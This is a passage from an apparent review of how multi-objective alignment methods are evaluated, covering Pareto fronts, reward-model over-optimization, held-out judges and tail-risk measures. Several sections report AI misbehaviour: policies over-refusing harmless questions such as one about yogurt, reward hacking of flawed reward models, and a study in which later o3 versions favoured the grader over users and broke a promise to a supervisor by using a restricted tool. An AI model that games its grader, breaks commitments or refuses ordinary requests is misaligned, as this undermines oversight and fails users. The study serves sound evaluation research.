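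Another older method, MO-ODPO, produced almost no range of trade-offs in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Its creators had used a larger model and longer training, so Lee and colleagues attributed the result to their own setup rather than to a weakness in the method. A reader who sees only a paper's final plot usually cannot tell whether an older method is weak or was trained badly.

### Harmful responses beside average scores

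Li and colleagues report both the average scores and the share of responses that count as harmless. The following results come from 8,210 test prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers with separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
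| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.79% |
| GAPO, first version | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |
| GAPO, second version | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19% |
| Trained only for helpfulness | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Trained only for harmlessness | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |

The Safe RLHF model dominates the starting model on the two averages, but the share of its responses that are harmless is 0.89 percentage points lower, or about 73 more harmful responses. Both differences in harmlessness are small enough that they could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that the training made the model more dangerous. It does show that average harmlessness can improve while the share of harmless responses falls in published results, as in theory.

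The models at the ends of the Pareto front are a clearer example. The model trained only for helpfulness gave harmful responses to 61 percent of the prompts, and the one trained only for harmlessness refused most of them, yet both are on the front. Fast RL, which adjusts the weights of the two goals during training, is not on the front because the first version of GAPO dominates it. But Fast RL is more useful than the model trained only for harmlessness and much safer than the one trained only for helpfulness.

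That version of GAPO has the best balance of averages in the table, but about 16 percent of its responses (roughly 1,330 of 8,210) were harmful. Ordinary users would probably see a much lower rate, since safety training datasets contain many provocative questions. The percentage is still easier to interpret than an average harmlessness of 7.92, because zero means no harmful responses and a developer can decide whether the rate is low enough.

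The percentage is a failure rate, so it doesn't measure how severe the failures are. It also depends on the cost model that supplied the harmlessness reward during training, so it could make the trained models look safer than they are.

Li and colleagues therefore added a comparison judged by GPT-4o, using 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. A different judge is a useful check, but 83 prompts are too few to rule out uncommon failures. A model that fails on 3.5 percent of such prompts would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 83. With 2,000 prompts, a model that fails on 0.15 percent would have about the same chance of passing them all.

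The team also tested the models on HH-RLHF after training only on PKU-SafeRLHF, which shows whether the improvement carries over to other prompts. On HH-RLHF, 89 percent of the responses from the first version of GAPO were judged harmless, compared with 75 percent for the starting model. The same cost model judged the responses on both datasets, so this test covers new prompts but not a new definition of harm.

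### Broken responses on a good front

Gu and colleagues noticed a different kind of failure, in which some models repeated themselves, as in "How are you? How are you? How are you?", or stopped after a few words. They counted a response as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or if any short phrase appeared in it more than three times. They then compared the collapse rates with the hypervolumes of the fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness.

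| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 7.0% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.633 | 41.9% |
| MODPO | 0.507 | 14.0% |
| One trained model per weighting | 0.378 | 35.4% |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.361 | 31.3% |
| MOD | 0.355 | 49.7% |

Rewards-in-Context has the second-best hypervolume but the second-worst collapse rate. MODPO, which trains directly on preference comparisons, produced a third as many collapsed responses but has a lower hypervolume. Neither axis measures repetition directly, and high average scores on both did not prevent it. Few developers would release an assistant that breaks down in four out of ten responses, so this is a direct case of a front hiding unacceptable behavior, although the collapsed responses are useless rather than dangerous.

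The rule is crude because it counts a four-word refusal or a song with a frequent refrain as a collapse. This could inflate the collapse rates of models that refuse briefly, but the example responses in the paper include obvious breakdowns.

Gu and colleagues blame the collapses on weighted sums, which they think teach a model conflicting patterns. Their results give only limited support for this explanation, because the choice of training data seems to have mattered much more. Plain fine-tuning on the whole dataset already produced a collapse rate of 36 percent, about the same as the later reinforcement learning with a weighted sum. When they fine-tuned on small, high-scoring subsets instead, the rate was 6.7 percent with a weighted sum and 6.1 percent with their own way of representing preferences.

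For the hypervolume comparison, Gu and colleagues also used only five weightings for MODPO and the separately trained models, because these needed more compute, and 11 for the other methods. Adding a point to a front can increase its hypervolume but never reduce it, so the methods with 11 points had an advantage.

### Choosing a reference point

Lee and colleagues calculated the reference point for their hypervolumes from their results. For each goal, they took the lowest average of any method at any weighting and subtracted a tenth of the range of averages on that goal. Like the reference point that Kong and colleagues chose, this one lies below every candidate, so even a very harmful model can add to the hypervolume.

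A rule of this kind also makes the result depend on the worst model in the comparison. Suppose one method produces a model with averages of 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.60 for harmlessness, and another produces a model with 0.60 and 0.90. A third method produces a weaker model with 0.55 and 0.70. The lowest averages are 0.55 and 0.60, and subtracting a tenth of each range puts the reference point at (0.525, 0.57). The hypervolumes of the first two methods are then

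First: (0.80 − 0.525) × (0.60 − 0.57) = 0.008

Second: (0.60 − 0.525) × (0.90 − 0.57) = 0.025

The second method is ahead. Now suppose the researchers add a very poor model with averages of 0.50 and 0.10, which all three of the others dominate. The reference point moves to (0.47, 0.02), and the hypervolumes become

First: (0.80 − 0.47) × (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.191

Second: (0.60 − 0.47) × (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.114

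The first method is now ahead, although neither model has changed. Including a bad baseline can therefore reverse the ranking of two better methods. Nothing suggests this happened in the MAESTRO comparison, where MAESTRO's curve was furthest out on both datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. But hypervolumes from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same reference point and scale.

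### What "worst-case" means in MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues begin by criticizing the use of averages in training. A single model that serves many weightings usually trains on a fixed mixture of them and may neglect rare or difficult ones. Suppose an update raises the model's weighted score by 0.1 for 90 percent of the weightings and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 10 percent, which already had the lowest scores. The average over weightings rises by 0.08, so ordinary training favors the update. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

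MAESTRO changes the mixture during training. In each round, the model first answers eight prompts that begin with randomly chosen weightings, written as percentages. An update rule then shifts the mixture toward the weightings with the lowest scores. The model answers 64 more prompts with weightings from the new mixture, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to raise its weighted reward on them.

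For two goals, the training problem is

maximize over policies π the minimum over mixtures p of E[w₁J₁(π, w) + w₂J₂(π, w)]

Here w is a weighting drawn from the mixture p, and Jᵢ(π, w) is the policy's average score on goal i when the prompt states that weighting. The minimum protects neglected weightings, but each Jᵢ is still an average over prompts and responses.

The same is true of the results that the paper labels "worst-case metrics". The main one is the minimum scalarized return, the lowest value of w₁J₁(π, w) + w₂J₂(π, w) across the 11 weightings tested. For helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, MAESTRO scored 0.760 and Bone Soups, the next best, scored 0.407. Users with unusual priorities would therefore get a better average response from MAESTRO, as measured by these reward models.

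The metric does not measure the worst response those users might get. Lee and colleagues' criticism of averaging over weightings applies equally to averaging over prompts.

Which weighting is judged worst served depends on the reward models' arbitrary zero points. Suppose a policy averages 0.8 on harmlessness when a user asks only for harmlessness, and 1.5 on helpfulness when a user asks only for helpfulness. The first user seems worse served. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score would raise the 0.8 to 1.8 and make the second user seem worse served. Comparing methods at one fixed weighting avoids this problem, because the added constant raises every method's score equally.

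A second metric, the gap between the best-served and worst-served weightings, has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that a model that ignores the stated weighting can have a small gap, so they recommend reading the metric together with the others.

### Weightings and dangerous requests

Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format by combining an instruction to be 80 percent harmless and 20 percent helpful with a question about how to make a bomb. With these weights, a dangerous answer gets a higher total reward than a refusal if its helpfulness score is higher by more than four times the amount its harmlessness score is lower. A good harmlessness reward model might make that impossible in practice, but the weighting itself does not rule it out. One of the 11 weightings on the plot is 100 percent helpful, which gives harmlessness no weight at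 all.

Putting all the weight on harmlessness also causes a problem. The paper includes three responses to a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists game animals such as deer and ducks. With equal weights, it adds advice about local laws and licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses outright, even though hunting is legal in many places. Equal weights look best here, but they would be a strange instruction for the question about the bomb.

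Yang and colleagues give an example of a more clearly harmful request, in which a user wants to get a job as a bank teller under a false identity. The response with full weight on helpfulness lists forged documents to obtain. The response with equal weights gives ordinary advice about job applications and ignores the fraud. The response with full weight on harmlessness claims not to understand the question. None of the three clearly declines and explains why.

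Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores by changing the numbers in the prompt, and they recommend additional checks and filters. Their plots show results without such filters, so the curves describe the model alone rather than a system a developer would be likely to release.

The 128-token limit on responses could also affect the results. It can cut off dangerous instructions before the most harmful part, which could make a model look safer than it would without the limit. It can also cut off a helpful answer before an important warning, which could make the model look more dangerous. A developer who planned to allow longer answers would need to test those as well.

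### The case for reporting averages

Researchers have practical reasons to report averages from reward models. Comparing six methods at 11 weightings on 3,000 prompts produces 198,000 responses for a single pair of goals. At one minute per response, a person would need 3,300 hours to rate them all. By comparison, Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on BeaverTails in about nine hours on one graphics processor. Requiring human ratings for every point on every front would exclude many university groups.

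However, a researcher who has already scored every response can calculate the share below a threshold, or the average of the worst 5 percent, with almost no extra computation. Expense therefore does not explain the lack of failure rates and tail measures. Errors in the reward model would affect these figures, but they also affect the overall averages. People could also rate a few hundred responses from the most promising models, including the lowest-scoring responses.

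Comparability is another reason to keep the usual practice of using the same reward models in training and testing. Li and colleagues argue that this ensures consistency across the two stages. It also shows whether an algorithm did what it was designed to do. If a method cannot raise the scores it trains on, there is little reason to expect better results from another judge. But the experiment by Bai and colleagues shows that success on this test is not enough, because a policy can keep improving on the training reward model after its gains on another have slowed.

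Lee and colleagues could also reply that their claim is about optimization, not safety. They repeated their main measurements with five random seeds, compared MAESTRO with the strongest baseline at three learning rates, and checked the ranking of the methods with reward models not used in training. They also showed that a model trained on one pair of goals could follow weightings for another pair. These results are good reasons to believe the narrower claim that MAESTRO gives users more control over the trade-off between average scores.

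The narrower claim is easier to overlook when the papers describe their purpose. Lee and colleagues introduce alignment as important for safe deployment, and Yang and colleagues call multi-objective alignment a critical step toward helpful and harmless AI systems. A developer reading the results for that purpose still needs to know how often a chosen model gives a harmful response. Of these four methods papers, only the one by Li and colleagues gives a figure for this.

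## Experiments that score the same responses with another judge

Most averages on published Pareto fronts, like the failure rate Li and colleagues report, come from the reward models used in training. Such a front shows how well each method raised the scores it trained on, and those scores depend only partly on how good the responses are.

To see why, split a reward model's score for goal i into two parts:

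r̂ᵢ(x, y) = rᵢ(x, y) + eᵢ(x, y)

Here rᵢ is the score that an ideal judge would give response y to prompt x, and eᵢ is the reward model's error. A policy π then appears on the plot at

Ĵᵢ(π) = Jᵢ(π) + E[eᵢ(x, y)]

If the average scoring error is the same for two policies, it doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Training can make the error differ, because it rewards a one-point error in a policy's favor as much as a one-point improvement. Suppose method A's plotted average is 2.0, of which 0.6 is error, and method B's is 1.7, of which 0.1 is error. A leads by 0.3 on the plot, but B's responses are better by 0.2.

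The standard test for this problem is to take the responses that each method has already generated at each weighting, score them with a held-out scorer and redraw the front. A held-out scorer is a reward model, language model or human rater that played no part in training. Since the responses stay the same, any change in the ranking must come from the scorer. The two scorers usually have different scales, so readers can compare the order of the methods and the shapes of the fronts, but not the scores themselves.

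### Rewards-in-Context under held-out reward models

Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF with a new reward model for each goal. Their own method, MAESTRO, still had the outermost front on both datasets. The front for Rewards-in-Context was well inside the fronts for the reinforcement learning methods.

They attribute the fall to Rewards-in-Context using the training reward models' scores as labels, which teaches a model to reproduce whatever those reward models score highly, including responses they overrate. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The reinforcement learning methods also used the same reward models in training, and they actively search for high-scoring responses, so they might have been expected to exploit the reward models' mistakes even more.

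The test also changed the ranking less than Lee and colleagues' word for the result, "collapses", might suggest. With the training reward models, Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails of the five methods with a reported value, and the new scorers made it look weaker still. The paper shows the re-scored fronts only as plots, so readers can't tell exactly how far any of them moved.

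### Refusing to discuss yogurt

On HH-RLHF, the new scorers exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward model that every method had trained on. When most of the weight is on harmlessness, the policies refuse innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model rewards these refusals, but the held-out one penalizes them.

When the training reward models score the responses, a policy that refuses more questions moves along the front, giving up helpfulness for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues found that when held-out scorers were used instead, the harmlessness-heavy half of every HH-RLHF front got worse on both axes, so policies from the middle of the front dominated those at its harmless end. A user who asks for more harmlessness therefore gets a model that is less useful and, by the held-out scores, no safer.

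Every method trained on the faulty reward model, so MAESTRO kept its lead despite the fault. A method can have the best front under both sets of scorers even when its policies refuse to talk about yogurt. Researchers who re-score a front mainly to check which method wins could therefore miss the more serious finding that half of the policies on it behave badly.

The problem does not appear on BeaverTails because its prompts are mostly harmful. Refusing them is usually correct, so both harmlessness models reward refusals. Lee and colleagues therefore treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison. It is cleaner for ranking the methods, but it has too few innocent questions to reveal over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Some of its prompts still don't deserve a refusal, such as the question about hunting for fun.

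### Language models as the second judge

A large language model can also be the held-out scorer. *Beyond Compromise* proposes a training method called PLC, which allows a temporary loss on one goal if the others gain enough. To evaluate PLC, the researchers trained models on HH-RLHF with equal weights and scored them with both the training reward models and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the results for models with 8 billion parameters. The paper's labels for the two single-goal models don't match their scores, so the table names each model by the goal on which it does better.

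| Model | Helpfulness, training scorer | Harmlessness, training scorer | Helpfulness, DeepSeek | Harmlessness, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 1.93 | 0.18 | 5.71 | 9.28 |
| GAPO | 1.72 | −0.33 | 5.18 | 8.87 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.42 | −0.10 | 4.41 | 8.56 |
| Rewarded Soups | −0.68 | −0.09 | 4.03 | 8.33 |
| Single goal, more helpful | 1.91 | −1.23 | 5.79 | 8.47 |
| Single goal, more harmless | −0.35 | 1.12 | 3.57 | 8.71 |

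The two judges rank the models almost identically on helpfulness, where only models with adjacent ranks swap places. They disagree much more on harmlessness, where GAPO rises from fifth to second and Rewarded Soups falls from third to last. GAPO made the same jump in a separate set of models with about 1 billion parameters, so the change is probably not an accident of one training run.

The Pareto front also changes with the judge. It consists of PLC and the more harmless single-goal model when the training reward models score the responses. When DeepSeek scores them, PLC dominates that model, and the more helpful single-goal model replaces it on the front. Neither GAPO nor Rewards-in-Context dominates the other according to the training reward models, but GAPO dominates according to DeepSeek.

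Rewards-in-Context ranks fourth in both harmlessness and helpfulness with either judge. This is a counterexample to the idea that it depends unusually heavily on its training reward models, although the base model and the new judge both differ from those Lee and colleagues used. The DeepSeek harmlessness averages are close together, between 8.33 and 9.28, and scores for individual responses have standard deviations of 1.6 to 2.8, so some of the middle ranks could change with another sample of prompts.

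A second judge can also separate methods that the training reward models rate about equally. Li and colleagues tested two versions of GAPO on HH-RLHF, and their average reward model scores across both goals were 11.19 and 11.23. GPT-4o rated the first version clearly higher, but it judged responses to a different and much smaller set of prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why training scores and true quality come apart

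The yogurt refusals are an example of over-optimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a stage at which raising the proxy score lowers the true one. The proxy is the score a policy trains on. Training often improves both scores at first, because the easiest way to get a higher score is usually to write a better response. Later, gains in the proxy score come increasingly from the reward model's mistakes.

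A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows the process. A policy can give three responses to a prompt: a good one with a true quality of 0.9, a mediocre one with 0.6 and a poor one with 0.4. It starts by giving the first two 49 percent of the time each, and the poor one only 2 percent of the time. The poor response has an irrelevant feature, such as a very confident tone, that the reward model mistakes for quality. The proxy score is

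0.6 × true quality + 0.4 × irrelevant feature

If the feature is 1 for the poor response and 0 for the others, the proxy scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, set to a strength of λ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r̂(y) / λ)

A smaller λ lets the policy move further.

| Penalty strength λ | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Share of poor responses |
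|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

The proxy score rises in every row. True quality rises while the policy mainly produces the mediocre response less often, then falls as the poor response increasingly replaces the good one. A reader can't tell from the proxy column where true quality starts to fall.

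The example also shows why a reward model's accuracy before training can be misleading. When the starting policy gives two different responses, the reward model scores the better one higher about 92 percent of the time. In the last row, almost every such pair contains the good response and the poor one, and the reward model scores the poor one higher. Its accuracy therefore falls to nearly zero, although the reward model has not changed.

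Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained policies on other reward models that imitated it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, a measure of how much the probabilities of responses had changed, and then declined. Doubling the early gain would therefore take about four times the divergence. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues extended the work to combinations of several reward models and found that the point where further gains become harmful depends on how the reward models' scores are correlated.

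The same rise and fall appears in newer training setups. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading each response. In a medical experiment, the gold score on a separate set of hard questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

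The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that train directly on preference comparisons, sometimes before a model has seen all the training data once. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses can also favor a reward model's mistakes. Even rewriting a prompt can cause the problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment in which a changed prompt raised a score for matching the expected reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying that reasoning's vocabulary, without making the model more precise at finding defects.

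However, an imperfect reward model does not always lead to this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists three other possible patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. For instance, a reward model that only adds a constant to every true score still ranks responses perfectly, so choosing the response it scores highest can do no harm.

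A reward model's mistakes matter mainly when they are among the responses that training favors. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares patterns of error and finds that a reward model can safely misjudge most responses if it ranks the best ones correctly. Getting only the top 10 percent right was enough to approach the ideal result at moderate KL divergence. When the errors were among the top responses, performance could look acceptable after a small change in the policy and then collapse after a larger one.

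This is a reason to be especially careful about the ends of a Pareto front. A policy at one end trains almost entirely on one reward model, so the other goal's score does little to discourage it from exploiting that model's mistakes. In the middle, a response must score reasonably well with both reward models. The HH-RLHF result fits this explanation because the worst damage was in the half with more weight on harmlessness. Plotting each policy's held-out score against KL divergence would show whether that score had passed its peak.

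### A reward model can be accurate and still produce a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas, summarizes a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that proves limits on how much collecting more data and training a more accurate reward model can help. The paper studies whether a reward model with low error on its training data guarantees a good policy.

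The paper measures a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best achievable true reward, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Suppose a developer accepts an average reward model error of up to ε and a regret below L. The paper calls a distribution of training data safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that data leads to an optimized policy with a regret below L, and unsafe otherwise.

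If the training data gives every possible response some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But how small the error must be depends on the probability of the rarest response. A language model can produce so many different responses that some must be extremely rare, which makes the required accuracy impractical.

The main negative result is that, for any fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe if the training data barely covers the responses of some bad policy. The proof constructs a reward model that is correct almost everywhere but gives very high scores to that policy's responses. The model's average error stays low because those responses are rare in the data, but the bad policy now maximizes the model's score.

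Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that receives requests for bomb instructions. Its reward model has learned to reward refusals and penalize ordinary harmful answers, but its training data contains almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose these answers make up 0.1 percent of the training data for such prompts, and the reward model scores them 1. Their true score is 0, while a refusal's true score is 0.9. If the reward model makes no other mistakes, its average error is only 0.001. A policy that maximizes the reward model's score will still answer every such request with bomb instructions in the cat-emoji format.

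Adding emoji examples to the data would fix this mistake, but there are many other styles. Suppose there are 101 harmful styles that do not overlap. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one must have a share below 1 percent. If ε is 0.01, a reward model could misjudge that style completely and still pass. With enough separate harmful styles, no distribution of training data is safe for that ε.

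The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy does not remove the problem. The paper proves a version of the result for RLHF with this penalty, which applies when every prompt has at least one bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. As a rough example, suppose a harmful response has a starting probability of one in a million and a true score one point below that of the alternatives, which all score the same. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the best policy gives the harmful response half the time if the reward model scores it about 1.4 points above the others. The reward model would have to be wrong by about 2.4 points on that response, but this adds only about 0.0000024 to its average error on the starting policy's responses. A rarer response requires a slightly larger mistake but adds much less to the average error.

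These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could pass the accuracy test, but not how often real training would produce one. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and it is still unclear how far these failures explain errors in practice. Lukas describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. For training without a penalty, the paper also gives exact conditions for safety as linear inequalities, but checking them requires the true reward function, which developers who need a reward model don't have.

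The theorem still weakens a common defense of Pareto plots, that the reward models behind them predict human preferences well. The models' accuracy is known only for the data used to measure it, and the policies on the plot may give responses very different from those in that data.

### Models that adapt to their grader

A policy can exploit a reward model without representing it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A more capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team is from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior.

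Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because both motives lead to the same answer. The researchers therefore made them conflict. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. For the second copy, the preferences were the other way around. The measure is

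(share of code in style f when the grader prefers f) − (share of code in style f when users prefer f)

A positive result means the model follows the grader more than the users. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither made the code better. Instilling the beliefs through training, rather than stating them in the prompt, also reduced the risk that a model would recognize the test and respond strategically.

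The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, on honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

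The 87 percent figure is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any of the documents. The 9 percent figure therefore shows how honest such a model can appear when it expects honesty to earn a reward. Re-scoring can't correct for this because it changes only the judge. If the model wrote its responses to suit an evaluation, every judge will score the same unrepresentative behavior.

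Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party, and on short Python tasks it identified the correct party each time. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. This version shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, which had also learned to cheat less thoroughly.

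These results come from coding tasks and unfinished versions of one model, so they don't show that released models behave this way in ordinary conversations. There is also no evidence that the much smaller models in the Pareto papers reason about their graders. The concern is greater for frontier models, because the training that improves their skills may also make their evaluation scores less informative.

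### How reliable the substitute judges are

A held-out scorer also makes errors. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often four scorers for AI-generated images agree with human preferences. They then trained an image model on only one of them, CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its description.

| Scorer | Agreement with people | Change in score after 400 training steps on CLIP |
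|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | +7.27% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −2.78% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +6.16% |
| HP | 88.5% | −4.38% |

Part of the gain in CLIP score came from sacrificing qualities that people care about, as measured by HPS and HP. But the verdict depends on the held-out scorer. ICT and HP agree with people almost equally often, yet the images improved by ICT's measure and got worse by HP's. According to Ba and colleagues, ICT mainly reflects how well the image matches the text, as CLIP does, while HP reflects human preference more broadly. A held-out scorer that measures nearly the same thing as the original scorer is a weak test, even if it is accurate.

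For text, Bai and colleagues' reward model agreed with people about as often as HPS does for images. Agreement rates for language-model judges are harder to find. *Beyond Compromise* prioritizes DeepSeek's scores because of their "higher consistency with human semantic judgment", but its main text includes no agreement rate to support this. Li and colleagues give none for GPT-4o in their main text either. When DeepSeek and the training reward models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but readers can't tell which without an agreement rate.

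An agreement rate would only partly settle the matter, because random errors do much less damage than systematic ones. Suppose people would prefer policy A's response to policy B's in 55 percent of comparisons. A judge that agrees with people 88 percent of the time, and errs at random, would prefer A in

0.55 × 0.88 + 0.45 × 0.12 = 53.8 percent

of comparisons. With an agreement rate of 60 percent, the figure would be 51 percent. Both judges rank A first if they see enough responses. It would take roughly 670 comparisons for the first judge to distinguish its result from a tie with 95 percent confidence, and about 9,600 for the second.

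More comparisons don't correct a judge's systematic errors. A judge biased toward refusals will favor a policy that refuses too much, however many prompts researchers use. It could still have a high agreement rate if most of the prompts in the accuracy test should be refused. A judge with 88 percent agreement and a consistent bias can be worse for comparing policies than one with 60 percent agreement and random errors.

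Scorers that learned from the same data are likely to have the same biases. If Lee and colleagues had replaced the GPT-2 harmlessness model with a larger one trained on the same HH-RLHF comparisons, the new model might also have rewarded the yogurt refusals, making the front look sound. For the same reason, Bai and colleagues' experiment with two halves of their dataset can detect a policy that exploits the peculiarities of one half, but not a preference that the crowdworkers expressed throughout. The best second judge is one whose mistakes come from a different source, such as different raters, instructions or kinds of prompt.

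Researchers can also counter over-optimization by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, because people then judge the responses that training has come to favor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work showing that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, with smaller gains in each round. Once researchers use a scorer in this way, or to decide when to stop training, it is no longer held out. Ba and colleagues, for instance, use GPT-4o during training to detect early signs of damaged images and remove the scorer responsible. This may well improve the images, but it means GPT-4o cannot be an independent judge of the result.

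Using several scorers at once makes it harder for a policy to benefit from any one scorer's mistakes. Ba and colleagues count the share of images that score higher than the original model's on every scorer. For their method, this was 48 percent with two scorers and 17 percent with four, which shows how much disagreement between scorers an average can hide. The other images weren't necessarily bad, because the count treats a tiny decline the same as a large one. Human raters preferred the method's images in nearly 80 percent of comparisons.

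*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing a trained model with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and separate safety tests in addition to its reward score. People also make mistakes, like the crowdworkers who preferred broken web links, and they can rate only a small share of the responses. Researchers can make better use of a small budget by asking people to judge the responses on which two automatic scorers disagree most, which would include a refusal to discuss yogurt.

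## Experiments on rare and severe failures

Averaging a judge's scores would hide rare failures even if the judge were perfect. Many researchers therefore use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average score over a fixed percentage of responses with the lowest scores, such as the worst 5 percent. In the earlier example, model A scores 8 for harmlessness 98 percent of the time and −10 otherwise, while model B always scores 7. A has the higher overall average, but over the worst 5 percent it averages only 0.8, compared with 7 for B, because 20 of A's worst 50 responses in 1,000 are failures.

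The ranking of A and B depends on what share of the worst responses is averaged. A averages 6.2 over the worst 20 percent, and it is ahead of B again if the share is larger than 36 percent. A 5 percent tail can also be too wide to show very rare failures. If a model scores −10 once in 10,000 responses and 8 the rest of the time, its average over the worst 5 percent is still 7.96, because nearly all of those responses score 8.

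### Weighting the worst responses

CVaR belongs to a larger family of measures, the spectral risk measures, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use to train language models. Each one is a weighted average of the quantiles of a cost distribution, where a higher cost means a more harmful response:

ρ(C) = ∫₀¹ φ(q) Q(q) dq

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, so 90 percent of responses have a cost of at most Q(0.9). The weight φ(q) is never negative, never falls as q rises, and averages 1, so a more harmful response never gets less weight than a milder one. Equal weights give the ordinary average. CVaR gives equal weight to responses in the high-cost tail and zero weight to the rest.

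In the example, A's weighted harmlessness is 8 − 18w, where w is the share of the total weight on A's worst 2 percent of responses. B scores higher when w exceeds 1/18, about 5.6 percent. The table shows results for several weightings from the paper and for CVaR for the worst 5 percent.

| Weighting | Weight on A's failures | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, φ = 1 | 2.0% | 7.64 | 7 |
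| Linear, φ = 2q | 4.0% | 7.29 | 7 |
| Power, φ = 3q² | 5.9% | 6.94 | 7 |
| Exponential, φ proportional to e^(3q) | 6.1% | 6.90 | 7 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 20% | 4.40 | 7 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 40% | 0.80 | 7 |

The linear weighting doubles the influence of A's failures but still ranks A first. A spectral measure makes explicit how much weight the tail gets, but evaluators still have to choose that weight.

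### Training on the whole cost distribution

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm on BeaverTails, and used both to compare two training methods over three random seeds. Safe RLHF limits the average cost, while their own method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the new policy's whole cost distribution with the starting model's.

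RAD takes its name from first-order stochastic dominance, which would require the new policy to have costs at least as low at every quantile. Few pairs of policies meet that standard, so RAD instead requires a minimum amount of improvement:

∫₀¹ w(q) × max(Q_start(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ 10

During training, the algorithm estimates the quantiles from a batch of responses. It rewards each response for helpfulness and adds a bonus for every quantile that the response's cost does not exceed. Changing the weights w(q) changes which quantiles matter most. The experiments used seven versions trained with different weights.

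The constraint can accept a policy whose worst responses have become more harmful, because the maximum in the formula counts every quantile that got worse as zero instead of subtracting it. Suppose every response from the starting model has a cost of 0, while a new policy's responses have a cost of −12 nine times out of ten and 50 otherwise. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the new policy passes even though the worst tenth of its responses is far more harmful.

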